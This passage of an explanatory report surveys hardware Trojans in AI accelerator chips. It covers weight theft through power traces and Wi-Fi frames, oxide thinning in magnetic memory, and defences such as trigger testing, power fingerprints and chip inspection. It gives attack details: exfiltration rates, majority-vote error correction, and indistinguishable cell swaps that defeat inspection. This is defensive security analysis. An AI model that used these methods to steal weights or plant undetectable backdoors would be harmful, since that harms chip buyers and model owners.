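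The Trojan removes the overlap by diverting current away from every converter but one when the attacker sends an image with a secret pattern of pixels. The attacker then sends an image that activates a single row, so the remaining converter receives current from one memory cell. The spiking frequency in the power trace reveals the current and therefore the weight. The simulated network had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so a full copy requires reading 41,000 weights.

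The researchers report recovering more than 90% of the weights with every memory technology they tried, but in their own results they recovered only 64.1% from one ferroelectric memory with a coarse converter. Two more bits of resolution raised that to 97.1%. With 5-bit converters, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65 percentage points of the original's for all four memory types.

The Trojan takes up less than 0.5% of the area, a limit the researchers set to avoid detection. While dormant, it changed the chip's power spectrum by less than 1.75 decibels. A change of 1.75 decibels is a factor of about 1.5 in power, so a defender with a trusted chip for comparison might notice it.

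Accidental activation could also expose the Trojan. With a secret pattern of 50 to 75 pixels, about one random test input in 1,000 activated a Trojan. Real images aren't random, but at that rate, a device processing one image a second would activate it about every 17 minutes. Any converters it switched off would stay off until the pattern appeared again.

### Leaking weights over Wi-Fi

A Trojan can also send the weights out by radio, so the attacker doesn't need to have the device. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) hide one byte in each Wi-Fi frame. Every frame starts with a fixed signal that helps the receiver synchronize. The Trojan uses eight of this signal's frequencies to carry one bit each, and weakens a frequency by 15% to send a 1. Weakening by 15% didn't change the intended receiver's error rate, but weakening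 by 20% raised it.

At full speed the device sends a frame about every 322 microseconds, so the Trojan leaks 3,105 bytes a second. Leaking a gesture SNN's 17 million bytes of weights would take 1 hour and 31 minutes if the device transmitted constantly. With full-sized frames, the device would also send about 25 gigabytes of its own data in that time. A doorbell that sent ten frames a second would take about 20 days to leak the same weights, or about 5 days if it stored them in 8 bits instead of 32.

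One pass was enough when the signal was strong, but about 7 in 10,000 bits were wrong when it was weaker but still usable. To correct these errors, the attacker can record the weights several times and take a majority vote on each bit. Nine passes, which would take about 14 hours for the SNN at full speed, made the error rate low enough for every model tested.

Barbaza and colleagues measured the radio link on two real boards, but the transmitting board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the radio link than for the hidden connection to the weight memory. That connection is easiest to make when the accelerator and radio share a chip, so a separate co-processor such as the AKD1500 would be harder to attack.

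A leak may not need extra circuits. Sorrentino and colleagues describe work by Meyers and colleagues, who maliciously trained a network's weights so that an FPGA's power use revealed the network's classifications.

### Altering magnetic memory during manufacture

*S-Tune* (2024) examines a manufacturing change that might impair the recognition of particular digits. The simulated accelerator stores weights in magnetic tunnel junctions, which have a thin oxide layer between two magnetic layers and can be in a high- or low-resistance state. A thinner oxide lets more current through, so reading a cell may flip its state. A foundry worker could change the oxide thickness across a whole wafer without seeing the circuit design.

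The results only weakly support the significant effect on selected digits that the abstract describes. The network misclassified 58 of 100 test digits before the attack. Flipping 0.05% of the weights raised this to 60. Errors increased for the digits 0, 4 and 9 but decreased for 1, 5, 6 and 7. With only about ten examples of each digit, one changed answer moves a digit's error rate by about ten percentage points.

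The simulated flips also don't match the proposed attack, because the researchers flipped bits in a single row of the crossbar, whereas a thinner oxide would affect every cell. They say the oxide must be thicker than 1.05 or 1.1 nanometers to be safe, depending on the direction of the flip, but the oxide in their normal device is 1 nanometer thick. By those figures, even an unaltered cell could flip when the chip reads it.

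### What the attacker needs

To plant a Trojan, an attacker needs access to the supply chain long before the attack, whereas altering an input requires line of sight to the camera or control of the data path. Some Trojans require access at several points in the supply chain. In the saturation attack, for example, the same attacker designs the chip, trains the network and controls the compiler.

A foundry worker acting alone couldn't easily carry out NeuroAttack on a general-purpose chip, because they would have to wire the Trojan to particular weight bits before anyone had chosen which network the chip would run. The attack makes more sense for a chip built to run one fixed network. The two weight-stealing Trojans avoid this problem because the attacker needs to know only the network's structure.

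Many Trojans also need a special input later. An attacker who can insert precise events may not need a Trojan, as the SpikeFool attacks on Speck2b showed. However, the saturation Trojan has a lasting effect after a single 15-millisecond input.

Adding a hardware Trojan is far too much work for someone who wants to get past a doorbell. It could be worthwhile for a government agency or a dishonest supplier that wants to disable military equipment at a chosen moment, especially because the owner can't remove the Trojan with a software update.

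### Testing for a trigger

A buyer could try to activate a Trojan by testing many inputs. For a saturation Trojan, Raptis and colleagues estimate the number of inputs as

d × N × 2^d

where N is the number of neurons and d the pattern length. The N-MNIST network has 1,790 neurons, so patterns of ten steps give about 18.3 million inputs. At two minutes each, computing them would take one graphics processor about 70 years.

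This estimate includes patterns that a neuron can't produce. If a neuron has to pause for one step after each spike, as the pattern 1010101010 suggests, only 144 of the 1,024 ten-step patterns are possible. Testing each on every neuron takes about 258,000 inputs, which one processor could compute in a year, or a hundred processors in four days. But the attacker can use a longer pattern. With 20 steps, there are 17,711 possible patterns, and testing them all takes nearly 32 million inputs.

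### Power fingerprints

Another method compares a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a chip known to be clean. A buyer may not have such a chip, and normal variation can hide the effect of a small Trojan.

*Security Protection for Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (2017) proposes a self-test that sends known data through an array of magnetic cells and raises an alarm if the result deviates too much. The table compares one set of maliciously altered arrays with three sets of unaltered ones.

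| Allowed deviation | Altered arrays detected | False alarms in the three unaltered sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 50%, 95%, 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 5%, 90%, 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 0%, 35%, 85% |
| 25% | 65% | 0%, 10%, 65% |

A 10% limit works fairly well for the first unaltered set but would reject most of the third. At 25%, the test flags the third set as often as it flags the altered arrays.

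### Inspecting the silicon

Inspectors can grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the intended layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four conventional chips with planted changes. They found every change on the chips made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometer processes but missed some on the 28-nanometer chip. The method raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells, according to Electronics For You.

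Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of tiny vertical connections in each cell, and found all the planted changes, including those on the 28-nanometer chip. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things yet look the same or nearly the same in these images, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. They swapped such cells in the design of a small conventional processor to create a backdoor that this kind of inspection can't detect. Designers can avoid the problem by not using the indistinguishable cells.

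Inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might put a Trojan in only part of a batch. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 have the Trojan and the buyer inspects 10, the chance of missing all 5 is 58%.

### Watching for the payload

A device could instead monitor its neurons while it runs. A saturated neuron should be easy to spot because it fires at every step, but most chips have no circuit for recording internal spikes. A maker that added such a circuit could also falsify the spike counts it reports for the Trojan neuron.

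A filter in front of the network could reject inputs that don't resemble normal data, which would probably include the 15-millisecond trigger. The buyer could build this filter from parts the chip maker doesn't control. The filter would have to let through unusual but harmless scenes, and it wouldn't stop a Trojan set off by a counter or one that constantly leaks weights.
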